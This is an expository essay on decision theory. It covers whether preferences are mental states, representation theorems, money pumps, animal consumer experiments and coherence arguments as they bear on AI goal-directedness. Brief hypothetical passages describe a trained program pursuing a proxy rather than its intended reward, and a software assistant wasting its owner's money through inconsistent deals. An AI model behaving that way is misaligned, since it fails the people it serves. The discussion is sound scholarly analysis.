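A game theorist needs to know how Rosa ranks all three outcomes, since this affects whether she passes the money on. But Rosa never chooses between the last two, because that choice is Ben's. Her decision also depends on what she thinks Ben would do, and if she keeps the money, we never see what he would have done. Hausman argues that we therefore couldn't define games like this one if people had preferences only between the options they choose from. Elections raise the same problem, because we explain a voter's vote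 by her preference about who wins, although she chooses only how to vote.

Most behaviourists, including Thoma, allow hypothetical choices, so they can say that Rosa prefers £15 to nothing because she would take the £15 if given the choice. This may be enough if she cares only about money. But if she also cares whether Ben is fair to her, she ranks Ben freely sharing the money against Ben freely taking it. Nobody can offer her that choice, because Ben would not be acting freely if she decided what he did.

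Hausman also doubts that a behaviourist can legitimately appeal to hypothetical choices, since nobody has made them. To say what Rosa would choose is to attribute to her a current disposition to choose in a certain way if she believed she had certain options. Hausman considers such a disposition a mental state. Guala would agree that Rosa has the disposition, but not that it has to be mental.

 

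The argument from games refutes the view that a preference is a pattern in actual choices alone. If hypothetical choices also count, the argument still shows that some preferences are about outcomes that none of the agent's own choices could determine.

### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma's main argument against mentalism starts with an example about her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that Thoma likes the taste of coffee better, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

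If the alternatives are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent unless she is indifferent. She isn't indifferent, since on each day she would have made the same choice even if she had to look for the drink. To find a consistent preference, we have to describe the alternatives in more detail, including whether she has a meeting. To cover other mornings, we may have to add whether the coffee is running low, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a visitor who drinks tea. If we keep adding whatever might matter, the alternatives become whole worlds.

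In explaining her choices, the flatmate mentions only simple desires, for the taste of coffee and for calm nerves, and not a preference for coffee on a morning with no meeting, plenty of coffee left and no visitor. Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed preferences. On an ordinary morning she drinks coffee because she likes it, without thinking about meetings. If she has a detailed preference, her simpler desires explain it. She concludes that economists should treat detailed preferences as descriptions of choices, and then look for the simpler desires that best explain the pattern.

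Hausman replies that her choices are no more detailed than her desires. All she did was drink coffee on one day and tea on the next. An economist who adds meetings to the description may still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because she has a sore throat. Assuming that preferences don't vary with circumstances is an idealisation on either view, and it is harmless when the circumstances it ignores don't matter to the question.

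In her *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) agrees with him about idealisation but restates her argument. We choose how much detail to include in describing the options so that the preferences fit the agent's choices, but the agent's states of mind may not explain those choices at that level of detail. A mentalist who wants one model both to fit the choices and to explain them may have to sacrifice one aim for the other. For example, an economist may need to describe whole baskets of shopping to get consistent preferences, even though the shopper was responding to the price of the eggs.

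Beck answers the original argument differently. He sees no reason for a functionalist to identify preferences with everyday desires. Whatever mechanism makes Thoma choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings could count as her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it and only part operates on a given morning. Thoma anticipated this reply and thought calling the whole mechanism a preference would explain nothing further.

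Beck thinks a mentalist utility function explains something when we consider many choices together. Suppose we observe someone only on days without meetings, and give coffee a higher utility than tea on every day. This fits all the choices we observed, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produces them, because a meeting would lead her to choose tea. A mentalist utility function therefore gives us information about causes by ruling out some mechanisms.

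The example works against a behaviourist who describes only past choices. But on Thoma's account, preferences also include what the agent would choose, so the function is still wrong about days with meetings. It remains a question whether a detailed ranking corresponds to anything in the agent beyond her simpler desires and the way they combine. Most rankings of whole worlds probably don't correspond to an evaluation that anyone has consciously made. That counts against reading a ranking as a record of deliberation, but functionalism doesn't require that reading.

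### What representation theorems can't establish

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not establish mentalism. They show that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility. As Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism*, it doesn't follow that she has those utilities in her head.

In one thought experiment, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and satisfies all the axioms. His beliefs and desires are then replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants. The case may seem far-fetched, and a functionalist could deny that beliefs and desires can change this much while preferences stay the same. But that is a claim about minds that doesn't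 follow from the theorem.

Someone who wants to use the theorem to find people's real beliefs and desires must add a premise linking them to the functions it produces. Meacham and Weisberg say that this premise is either empirical or a definition. If it is empirical, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. People who know that cockroaches are harmless still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. We could invent utilities to fit this behaviour, but they would include every passing impulse and no longer measure what people want.

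Weaker versions of the premise have their own problems. If expected utility theory is only approximately true of people, other theories describe them better. If it would be true of people who satisfied the axioms, we have no evidence about such people, since our own preferences regularly violate those axioms. If we define a person's utilities as the numbers in the theorem, we can't be wrong about them, but we need a further reason to think they have anything to do with her desires.

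The same gap affects the use of decision theory as advice. A common argument says that we ought to maximise expected utility because rational preferences satisfy the axioms, and anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the axioms require only that we could be described as maximising it. They imagine Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If the rest of his behaviour fits, he satisfies the axioms and we can describe him as a puritan who maximises the utility of abstinence, even though he acted against what he most wants.

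In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) prefers the mentalistic interpretation when the aim is to describe how people decide, but thinks we need the behaviouristic one when the aim is to say how they should decide. His preference for the mentalistic interpretation in descriptive work fits the arguments about causes, since a theory meant to explain choices needs something that could produce them.

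Whether an agent maximises expected utility can depend on how utility is interpreted. Suppose w measures how strongly Mira desires an outcome, and she ranks gambles by their expected √w. She therefore takes a certain 4 over an even chance of 0 or 9, and her preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. On the behaviouristic interpretation, her utility is √w, and she maximises its expected value. On a mentalistic interpretation that identifies utility with strength of desire, her utility is w, and she fails to maximise its expected value, since the gamble she turned down averages 4.5.

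If "maximise expected utility" is advice about strengths of desire, the axioms can't justify it, because someone can satisfy them without following it. If it means only that a person's preferences should satisfy the axioms, the theorem links the advice exactly to the axioms, but the advice no longer implies that Jones should drink his whisky. Meacham and Weisberg would rather keep the advice about real desires and defend it as philosophers defend ethical claims, by testing it against considered judgements about particular cases.

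## Why describe an agent by what it optimises?

People who disagree about whether preferences are states of mind can still agree on a more modest use of the word. In this sense, "the agent prefers A to B" means that the agent's choices are organised to bring about A rather than B when it can. This can be true whether or not the agent feels anything, benefits from A, or stores a higher number for A than for B. A utility function summarises many such statements.

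The word "organised" makes this more than a description of one act. Suppose a cat goes to the kitchen at six every evening, when its owner fills its bowl there. If the owner moves the bowl to the hall and the cat starts going there instead, its choices are organised around the food. If it keeps going to the kitchen for months, they aren't. Seeing the cat visit the kitchen once wouldn't show which is true.

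In *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, Rachlin, Green and colleagues similarly regard the economic theory of demand as more a definition of utility than a theory in psychology.

### Selfish, altruistic and principled players

This reading leaves open what the agent is trying to bring about, so one theory can cover people with very different motives. Nadia and Felix play a game in which each must cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. They receive the following sums in pounds, with Nadia's first:

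| | Felix cooperates | Felix defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nadia defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Nadia cares only about her own money, she defects, because that gets her £5 instead of £3 if Felix cooperates, and £1 instead of nothing if he defects. If Felix also cares only about his own money, they both defect and get £1 each, although they would have got £3 each if both had cooperated. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

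Now suppose that Nadia values a pound for Felix as much as a pound for herself. Her utility for each outcome is the total amount of money:

| | Felix cooperates | Felix defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia cooperates | 6 | 5 |
| Nadia defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now gives her more utility whatever Felix does, 6 rather than 5 if he cooperates and 5 rather than 2 if he defects. The game is therefore no longer a prisoner's dilemma for her. If Felix is still selfish, he will defect and take the £5, leaving her with nothing. She may be worse off than if she had also defected, but she prefers this outcome to £1 each.

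Nadia might also care about Felix's money, but less than her own. Her utility would then be her own money plus k times his, where k is between 0 and 1. If he cooperates, she gets 3 + 3k by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she cooperates if k is above 2/3. If he defects, she gets 5k by cooperating and 1 + k by defecting, so she cooperates if k is above 1/4. With k at 1/2, she wants to do the opposite of what she expects him to do. When he cooperates, defecting gains her £2 and costs him £3, which she counts as £1.50. When he defects, cooperating costs her £1 and gains him £4, which she counts as £2.

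A player who cares only about keeping a promise to cooperate ranks the two outcomes where she cooperates above the other two. A player who wants to treat Felix as he treats her could rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and the two unequal outcomes last. She cooperates if she is confident enough that he will.

The payoffs in a game must already include everything the player cares about. Suppose a theorist writes down only the money, predicts that Nadia will defect, and then sees her cooperate. He got her payoffs wrong, so her cooperation doesn't show that she is irrational. It is also a mistake to say that a kind player would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are utilities. If her payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 already reflect her kindness, the theorist is counting it twice.

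But cooperation alone doesn't show that a player cares about the other one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes computer programs that read each other's code before they choose. One of them cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of this program will both cooperate, even with the original payoffs. It would be a mistake to infer that each program values the other's winnings, because the players' information has changed, not their preferences.

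### Choosers with different inner workings

A supermarket chain may set its prices through managers, software and custom, without anyone calculating which prices would maximise profit. An economist can still describe the chain as maximising profit if its prices respond to costs and competitors as that description predicts. Thoma points out that researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours in important ways.

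Kagel, Battalio and colleagues gave rats and pigeons a limited number of lever presses, with different levers delivering different rewards. *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (1975) showed that animals consume less of a reward when it takes more presses to get. *Demand curves for animal consumers* found that this held whether or not the researchers adjusted the animals' budgets of presses to compensate.

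In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) ran a similar test with three capuchin monkeys that they had taught to trade aluminium discs for food. In each session, a monkey had 12 discs to spend, one at a time, on pieces of apple or on a second food that it liked about as much. Each piece cost one disc. Once the monkey's choices had settled, the experimenters halved the price of apple by giving two pieces for a disc. They also reduced the monkey's budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that it could only just afford what it had been buying.

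| Monkey | Second food | Discs before and after | Share spent on apple before and after | Pieces of apple before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | Gelatin | 12, 10 | 47%, 69% | 5.6, 13.8 |
| NN | Grapes | 12, 10 | 42%, 64% | 5.0, 12.8 |
| AG | Gelatin | 12, 9 | 51%, 50% | 6.1, 9.0 |

Before the change, FL bought an average of 5.6 pieces of apple and 6.4 cubes of gelatin. At the new prices these would have cost him 9.2 discs, so he could still afford them. If he had switched to 4 pieces of apple and 8 cubes of gelatin, which cost 10 discs at the new prices, his purchases would have violated the weak axiom of revealed preference, because he could have bought that combination for 12 discs at the old prices and didn't. In fact he bought 13.8 pieces of apple and about 3 cubes of gelatin, which he could not have afforded before. The other two monkeys' purchases were also consistent with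 the axiom.

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, random behaviour can pass this test too. The two experimenters changed sides after every trade, so a monkey that always reached to the same side would spend half its discs on apple at any price. AG did almost exactly this. FL and NN spent a significantly larger share on apple once it was cheaper, which inattention doesn't explain. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* provides further evidence that capuchins notice prices. Seven monkeys had no significant preference between two brands, but after a price change all seven preferred the cheaper one. Six chose it at least 94% of the time, and the seventh 70%.

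Whether FL maximises utility depends on how strictly we define maximising. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, tested Chen and colleagues' data in three ways. The strictest test requires one utility function to fit every session. Only NN passed it, because some of FL's and AG's sessions before the price change contradict sessions after it. All three monkeys passed the two less strict tests, one of which requires only that a monkey's average purchases be consistent, while the other allows its tastes to vary from session to session, as they might with its mood. The data therefore support saying that FL's average purchases fit a utility function, but not that a single ranking explains everything he bought.

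The difference also matters when researchers compare species. Allen and colleagues note that experimenters usually observe one choice per budget from a person but many from an animal, and test only the average of the animal's choices. That test is easier to pass, which can make an animal look as consistent as a person.

### Predicting new choices

A utility function can predict choices that nobody has yet observed. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, offered two rhesus monkeys repeated choices between two bundles, each containing some amount of two drinks. They adjusted one of the amounts until the monkey chose each bundle half the time, which they took as indifference. One monkey would give up about two units of blackcurrant juice for one of grape juice. If that rate holds for all amounts, we can predict that the monkey will usually choose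 0.3 ml of grape juice over 0.5 ml of blackcurrant, even if nobody has offered it that choice.

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found 921 such points of indifference. They fitted curves to the points and used the curves to make predictions beyond the fitted data, and the monkeys' choices matched those predictions. The monkeys' preferences were also transitive, and remained consistent when the researchers offered three bundles instead of two. But the predictions were about frequencies. The monkeys chose the bundle they ranked higher more often, but not every time.

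In *Risky choice*, researchers gave three rhesus monkeys thousands of choices between gambles modelled on the Allais paradox and the common-ratio effect. The monkeys violated the independence axiom of expected utility about as often and as strongly as people do. A model that adjusts the weight given to each probability explained their choices better than expected utility did. We can still describe these monkeys as maximising something, but not expected utility.

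Predictions can also fail because of how we describe outcomes. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, two people offered capuchins the same gamble, an even chance of one or two pieces of apple. One person showed the monkey one piece and sometimes added another. The other showed it two pieces and sometimes took one away. The five monkeys traded with the first person 71% of the time. If their utility depended only on how much apple they received, they would have had no reason to prefer either person, so a better description of the outcome has to include how many pieces they were first shown.

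### Three claims about maximising

"The agent maximises u" can mean that the agent behaves as if it were maximising u, that it computes u for each option and picks the one with the highest value, or that it was designed or selected to maximise u. All three are true of a good chess program if u is its chance of winning, but each can be true without the others.

Suppose AG was inattentive and reached to the same side every time. On average he would spend half his discs on each food. So would a buyer who maximised u = xy, where x is the number of pieces of apple and y the number of gelatin cubes. With 9 discs and apple at half price, such a buyer gets 9 pieces of apple and 4.5 cubes of gelatin, exactly the amounts AG averaged. On average, then, AG behaves as if he maximises xy. But he doesn't multiply anything, and neither a breeder nor natural selection made him maximise xy.

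A woman looking for a flat gives each one marks for light, rent and distance from work, adds them up and takes the flat with the highest total. She is bad at arithmetic, so the flat she takes often isn't the one with the most marks. She computes u and acts on the result, but her choices don't maximise u, and nobody designed or selected her to maximise it. (If "computes and maximises" required her to get the sums right, she would also have to behave as if she maximised u.)

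Suppose engineers train a program to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. The program may learn only to run to the right. If the engineers then move the coin, the program runs past it. They selected the program for collecting coins, but it doesn't behave as if it were maximising coins in the new levels, and it may never have computed where the coin was. According to Levine, trained agents commonly don't adopt the reward as their own goal, especially in circumstances that differ from their training.

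Selection can still give us reason to expect agents that behave like maximisers. A trader who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps he has what he started with and less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that we can model as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. This argument assumes that someone is there to exploit the trader. We also can't infer from it what the surviving traders maximise, since a miser and a philanthropist can both avoid cyclic preferences.

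Biologists use the same idea when they describe an organism as trying to leave as many descendants as possible. Samir Okasha defends this practice in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), but only for organisms whose evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. Some genes spread by getting into more than their fair share of an animal's sperm or eggs, even when this reduces its fertility. Where there is much conflict of this sort, describing the animal as a single agent with a single goal is misleading. Even when the description fits, it doesn't imply that the organism wants descendants, just as a plant can grow towards the light without wanting anything.

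### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of describing systems this way. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what would achieve those goals if its beliefs were true. A chess player can predict that a program will take her undefended queen without knowing anything about its code. If she took the physical stance instead, she would have to work out what the electricity in the computer will do. Levine observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person operating it asks what it was trying to do.

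On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a measurement. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for calculating the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". They tested it only in small, simple grid worlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead starts with a utility function and models how a system that pursued it, perhaps imperfectly, would behave.

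For example, a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on one side, chosen at random, and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we ignore the cheese, we can only give each turn a probability of 50%, but if we assume that the mouse is an imperfect cheese-seeker, we can give the turn towards the cheese 80%. We can score each forecast by the average base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The first forecast scores −1 and the second about −0.72, so assuming the goal improves our predictions by about 0.28 bits per turn. The improvement would be one bit for a mouse that always turned towards the cheese, and zero for one that turned at random.

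*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse's score does depend on which goals we test. If it were following a draught that usually came from the cheese, a model with warmth or fresh air as the goal might fit its behaviour better. But once we have chosen a goal and a way of scoring, the result depends on the mouse, and choosing cheese as the goal doesn't make it a good predictor of the mouse's turns.

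In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs we could consistently attribute to a system if we knew how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They pair the system with an imagined environment in which an event called success may occur. If the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success there, we may treat the system as trying to succeed and as believing it is in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

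Beliefs attributed in this way can be surprising. McGregor and colleagues discuss a problem with the following structure. A rescue beacon has to get one message through, and its first attempt has a 90% chance of working. For the second attempt, it must choose between two channels. One works only if the first message got through, and the other only if it didn't. The beacon can't tell whether the first message got through, but it should use the channel that works after a failure, because the second attempt matters only if the first failed. We could therefore describe it as believing that the first message failed, although the chance of that was only 10%.

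Some interpretations are trivial. For any system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, we can imagine an environment in which exactly that behaviour is best, because any departure from it would make success permanently impossible. We could describe a vending machine as believing that it will fail forever unless it dispenses crisps when someone presses B4. This description is consistent but useless, because we would have to know what the machine does before we could work out what it believes. McGregor and colleagues don't offer a way to pick out the useful interpretations, although they suspect that taking account of a system's limited memory and reasoning would help. A predictive score like the mouse's is one way to do it, provided we choose the goal before we see the behaviour.

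### When circumstances change

A thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets even colder. An electrician could predict this without knowing anything about the thermostat's "goal", but someone who had only watched it keep rooms warm would expect the room to warm up.

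This is a serious objection to describing agents by what they optimise, because we often want predictions for circumstances that nobody has observed. It applies to animals too. Kagel and colleagues found that large changes in the relative prices of essential goods severely disrupted the animals' behaviour as consumers.

One reply is that every description has a limited range. The electrician's wiring diagram also stops being accurate if a wire melts. Another reply is that rewiring tests whether the thermostat's choices are organised around the temperature, as moving the bowl tested the cat. The thermostat fails this test, so we should say only that it keeps a room at 20 degrees when it is connected to a heater. If an agent finds a new way to reach the same result each time we block the old one, we have much better reason to expect it to do so again.

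A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine explains, shows how much we can learn from an agent like that. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments for a disease with two variants, A and B. The first treatment cures 90% of patients with A, the second cures 60% of patients with B, and neither works on the other variant. If we tell the doctor the proportion of patients with A, and vary it, she should switch treatments when it reaches 40%, because 0.4 × 90% equals 0.6 × 60%. Anyone who saw her switch at 40% could infer that she acts as if the first treatment is one and a half times as effective as the second.

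Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, if an agent chooses nearly optimally after every one of a large family of changes to its environment, we can infer from its choices an approximately correct model of the relevant causes. The agent must know which change has been made, and we must already know its utility function, because otherwise the same choices fit many combinations of goals and beliefs. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent stores the model internally. But it does imply that a device as simple as a thermostat can't succeed across all those changes, because its responses don't contain enough information about what causes what.

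The replies help only if someone has varied the relevant circumstances. The engineers who trained their program to collect coins could have watched it succeed on a million levels with the coin on the right without learning whether it would look for a coin anywhere else.

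## Can any behaviour be described as maximising utility?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising utility, provided that the utility function may depend on everything the agent does. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made the point with a robot that only twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be a movement the robot could make next. Define U(h, a) as 1 if a is the movement the robot would make after h, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot twitches left, left and then right. Each movement scores 1, so the total is 3. Any other sequence of three movements includes at least one that scores 0, so its total is lower. The robot therefore maximises the sum of U.

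The same recipe works for a chess champion, a thermostat or a stone. It also works if a random number generator drives the twitches, as long as we score 1 for every movement that has some chance of occurring. A robot that twitches left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time maximises U whichever way it twitches, although U doesn't specify these probabilities. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions two other functions that would fit the robot. One gives the highest value to the exact course of events that unfolds, including the twitches, and the other gives every outcome the same value.

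This proves that "the agent maximises some utility function" rules out no behaviour when the function may depend on whole histories. It doesn't imply that the agent has a goal in the ordinary sense. A robot whose goal was to twitch as often as possible would keep its battery charged, but Shah's robot lets the battery run down. We also can't use U to predict the robot's next movement, because we have to know the movement before we can write U down.

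The construction does not show whether a simpler function also fits the agent, or whether the agent itself represents a utility function. Shah thought an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write out in full has to be fairly simple.

### Limiting what utility may depend on

The claim that an agent maximises utility becomes informative once we say what the utility function is allowed to depend on. Suppose a collector starts with stamp A and £10. She pays £1 to swap A for B, £1 to swap B for C, and £1 to swap C for A, which leaves her with A and £7. We can ask whether she maximises any function of her final stamp and money.

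If she treated each swap as her last, then u(B, 9) > u(A, 10), u(C, 8) > u(B, 9) and u(A, 7) > u(C, 8), so u(A, 7) > u(A, 10). If she foresaw all three swaps, she chose to end with (A, 7) when she could have kept (A, 10) by refusing every offer, so u(A, 7) is at least as high as u(A, 10). In both cases, no utility function that rises with money fits her choices.

A utility function over the collector's whole history would fit her behaviour, since she may enjoy owning each stamp in turn. Such a preference is plausible. As Grace points out, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where he started with less money, yet the airline hasn't tricked him. If we allow only functions of the final state, we can judge the collector inconsistent, but we would wrongly judge the tourist inconsistent too. The restriction is therefore a claim about what the agent cares about, and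 it needs its own evidence.

### Money pumps

A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because they would lead someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a corrupt dean in 1955 and an academic with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only a little money. But she prefers assistant to full, because the pay is much higher.

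She starts with the full professorship. The dean moves her to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship, charging her a $20 bribe for each swap. The three swaps leave her $60 poorer.

She can easily resist this version if she knows all the offers in advance, because she can see that accepting the second swap will lead her to accept the third. She therefore stops after the first swap and keeps the assistant post, which she prefers to her original contract even after one bribe.

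Gustafsson gives another version that works against people who look ahead. The academic again holds the full professorship. The dean announces three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as the academic accepts one.

1. She can pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. She can swap it for the associate post.
3. She can swap it for the assistant post.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. But she knows she would accept the third offer, since she prefers assistant to full. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. That means at the first offer she is choosing between paying $20 for the full professorship and ending up as an associate. If she prefers full to associate by more than $20, she pays.

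Paying is sensible given what she expects to do later. Gustafsson objects to her preferences, because they prevent her from relying on herself to refuse all three offers. He holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so it is enough that her preferences would lead her to pay in a possible situation, even if such deans are rare. That may be a good reason to call cyclic preferences irrational, but it isn't a reason to expect that real agents won't have them. To predict whether they will, we need to know how often cycles make an agent lose something, and whether anything corrects the agent when they do.

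### Can an agent with gaps in its ranking avoid losses?

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to do worse than it could by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no such theorems exist. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage start from axioms about preferences and don't mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

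Thornley concentrates on completeness because an agent with an incomplete ranking has no single utility function, and because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness. The graduate from the earlier example does not rank the music job against the legal job, whether or not the legal job pays an extra £500. If she holds the legal job with the extra £500, someone could offer to swap it for the music job, and then to swap the music job for the legal job without the £500. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and give up £500 for nothing.

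She might, but her preferences don't force her to. She can adopt a policy of never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the better legal job for music, she refuses the worse legal job, which she can do happily because she doesn't prefer it to music.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent can take X now or wait and choose between Y and Z. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y, because the agent would then have to take Z over Y. But by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would see that waiting could lead only to something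 worse than X, so it would take X.

Gustafsson had already designed a money pump to catch people with incomplete preferences who are careful. Suppose the graduate still holds the better legal job, and that £10 or £20 is too little to give her a preference between law and music. She knows that she will get the following offers, and that they stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay £10 and keep the legal job.
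2. Pay £20 and keep the legal job.
3. Swap it for the music job.
4. Swap it for the music job and pay £10.

At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the options, so she might do either. She should therefore accept the third, because refusing it might leave her with the music job less £10 and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the music job. At the second offer, she is in effect choosing between the legal job less £20 and the music job, so again she might do either. By the same cautious reasoning, she should accept the first offer, because refusing it might leave her with the legal job less £20 and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the legal job less £10. She therefore pays £10 to keep the legal job, which she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

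Thornley's policy would also protect her here. If she had turned down the music job at the third offer, she wouldn't accept a worse version of it at the fourth, so she would keep the legal job for free. If she had refused to pay £10, she wouldn't pay £20. She therefore has no reason to pay at the first offer. Gustafsson rejects the policy because he thinks a rational choice depends only on the options still open. By the fourth offer, the free swap for music is gone, so he sees no reason why having refused it should matter.

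So the disagreement is about whether it can be rational to let past options guide a present choice. Even if Gustafsson is right, we can't predict from that alone how agents will behave, because an agent needs only a memory to follow Thornley's policy, and following it doesn't make the agent worse off by its own ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. They suggest building AI tools whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't form a single utility function across tasks.

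One reply is that an agent following the policy behaves as though its ranking were complete. This is true within a single series of offers. The graduate who swaps the better legal job for music, and then refuses the worse legal job, does what someone who ranked music highest would do. But if she forgets past offers when a new series begins, she may choose music over the better legal job in March and the worse legal job over music in June, and no complete ranking fits both choices. If she remembers every offer, she can never accept the worse legal job after March. In that case, the longer she follows the policy, the fewer gaps an observer can find in her ranking, even if she never comes to prefer one career to the other.

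### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks that coherence still affects what behaviour we should expect. Her first point is that an argument can change how likely a behaviour is without making any behaviour impossible. Her second is that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so it isn't enough for an observer to find a function that fits the behaviour.

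She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple is enjoying a quiet moment together. In the other, a couple is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the street, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple has settled the argument. Similarly, if a creature twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so. U would fit its twitching perfectly, but we couldn't use it to predict that the twitching was about to stop.

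In a more realistic case, a software assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner can't attend the classes, so she now pays $6 for what $5 would have bought. If the assistant wants her to have a good membership and to keep her money, but weighs the two differently from one deal to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. Someone could instead say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

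Grace says that waste like this could lead an agent to correct itself, lead its makers to correct it or select a better one, or cause it to lose out to competitors that waste less. She expects the corrected agent to resemble the original. If an agent treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls in some trades and fifteen in others, it is likely to settle on a figure such as twelve, and very unlikely to develop a taste for the exact sequence of trades it used to make. Because it no longer buys at fifteen and sells at ten, it will pursue balls more effectively. Grace therefore expects pressure towards coherence to push agents, on the whole, towards pursuing goals.

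She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still choose inconsistently in Allais's examples. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Shah replied that he mostly agreed, and they identified their misunderstanding. Grace distinguishes weakly having goals, which means that something sometimes moves the agent towards some outcomes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument is about how an agent might get from the first to the second. Shah argued that we can't infer even weak goals from intelligence alone. He thought, for example, that a highly capable expert system might not care about anything. So if engineers have already built something that tries to save its owner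 money, Grace's argument gives reason to expect it to get better at this, but we can't use the argument to predict whether they will build such a thing.

Richard Ngo raises a different objection in a comment on Grace's post. He compares expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but we don't know what it would mean for a real person to have 40 of them. Ngo thinks we know equally little about what it means for a real agent to be "a coherent expected-utility maximiser", unless the phrase just describes its behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a system of health points that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agrees, but says it wouldn't help someone design an artificial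 liver.

Ngo's objection is weakest for cases like the gym membership, where we can say how much money is wasted and whom the waste harms. It is more serious when we want to know what an agent with many conflicting urges would become, because that depends on how the urges work, which a utility function doesn't describe.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Philosophers met the same problem when arguing about whether the axioms are true. In the earlier example, a parent would rather toss a coin than choose which of her children gets a free car, although she thinks the two results equally good. Her preference seems to violate expected utility theory. But we can treat a child getting the car after a fair toss as a different outcome from the same child getting it because the parent chose. If the first has a utility of 1.2 and the second a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2, so she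 maximises expected utility by tossing the coin.

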